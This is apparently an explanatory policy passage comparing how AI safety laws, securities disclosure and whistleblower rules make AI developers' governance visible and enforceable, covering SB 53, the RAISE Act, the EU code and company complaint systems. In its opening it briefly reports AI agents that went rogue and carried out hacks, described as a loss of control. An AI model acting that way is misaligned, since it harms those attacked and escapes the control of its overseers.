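Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer. The law generally requires developers to report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls the narrower approach a mistake. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes some of SB 53's weakening to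 technology industry lobbying.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, follows a similar model but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. This addresses the main weakness of the California approach, since an auditor can compare a company's published process with its internal records. The Index's reviewers warned that such laws will help only if governments enforce them rigorously.

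The European Union's code of practice requires more detail about governance but makes less of it public. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for the largest risks at every level of the company and give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, so a journalist can learn much less than the regulator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the EU's AI Act also binds companies that don't sign.

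The filings required by securities law reveal the most about who controls a company, although they are meant for investors. A company listed in the United States must publish its charter and its most important contracts. Every year it must also name its directors, disclose their shareholdings and describe the board's role in overseeing risk. It does not have to publish the board's minutes or how each director voted.

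A listed company must also tell investors within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. Jay Kreps left one of the Trust's seats on Anthropic's board in May 2026, before the company was listed, and loops could only presume that the reason was a conflict of interest. Anthropic would now have to disclose a disagreement that led a director to resign. The rule does not cover the Trust's members, so a trustee could still leave over a dangerous model without Anthropic having to explain why.

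Securities rules give outsiders much less information about the other companies. OpenAI and DeepSeek are not listed. Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet's filings, which cover advertising in far more detail than DeepMind's two safety councils.

### When a published promise becomes enforceable

Before SB 53, a company that broke its voluntary framework risked only its reputation. Now a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

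The duty only requires a company to follow the text it wrote. OpenAI's chief executive, for instance, could ignore the Safety Advisory Group and still follow the company's framework. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers now have a reason to write vaguer promises, which are harder to break. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, though competition could explain this as well as the law does.

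OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how hard it would be to prove a violation. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but the company paused only some training before it confirmed Astra's rating. The continued training might have broken the rule if the duty to halt began with the first warning that Astra might be Critical, but OpenAI probably complied if the duty began only with the confirmed rating. An investigator would need the company's internal records to decide. No regulator appears to have accused OpenAI of breaking this rule.

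The maximum fine for one violation is also small. In the earlier example of two rival developers, one lost $300 million in sales by waiting to fix a flaw, which is 300 times that fine. The fine alone would rarely change a company's decision, though the company might still obey to avoid an investigation, bad publicity or several fines at once.

Nobody seems to have paid such a fine yet. The closest thing to a test in 2026 was Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises, which failed because he sued too late. OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger than a published framework in one respect, because the company cannot change it on its own.

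Investors can also sue a listed company over false statements. Courts usually treat a general claim to care about safety as too vague to sue over, but a claim that a committee reviewed a model before its release is specific enough to be false. Securities law therefore gives listed companies a reason to describe their committees accurately, and perhaps to say less about them.

### Staff who report that the company broke its own rules

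A company may state that a committee reviews every model, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the committee reviewed the latest one, though employees often can. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to complain internally and monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has adopted very similar rules.

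Breaking a published framework is now illegal in California, so an employee who reports that a company skipped a safety test promised in its framework can have legal protection even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the company had described the test only in a blog post or in a private contract with its own nonprofit, the employee might have to show that the public was in danger.

The protection also leaves out most of the staff, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a missing test would not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group and weakening its safeguards. California's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report a breach of any statute,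 but neither law does much to protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

Companies' policies for handling employee complaints differ in which protections they include. The Future of Life Institute scored nine policies on 29 criteria. Anthropic got full marks for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous employee, but zero for promising to acknowledge a complaint within a week. OpenAI got zero on the first and full marks on the second. No company got any credit for checking, a year after an investigation, whether the employee who complained had faced retaliation.

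Retaliation is hard to prove from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed the erotic version of ChatGPT. The order of events is suspicious, but it does not show that her opposition was the reason. Retaliation is also hard to prove in the case of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed later that year, because the public has only partial accounts of what happened.

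Companies could make their complaints systems easier to judge by publishing how many reports they receive, what the reports concern and what happened next. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing figures. None of the nine AI developers in the Index got any credit for measuring how well its system works. A very low number would be worth asking about, because if a company with thousands of employees receives no complaints, its staff are more likely to be afraid of reporting problems than to have none to report.
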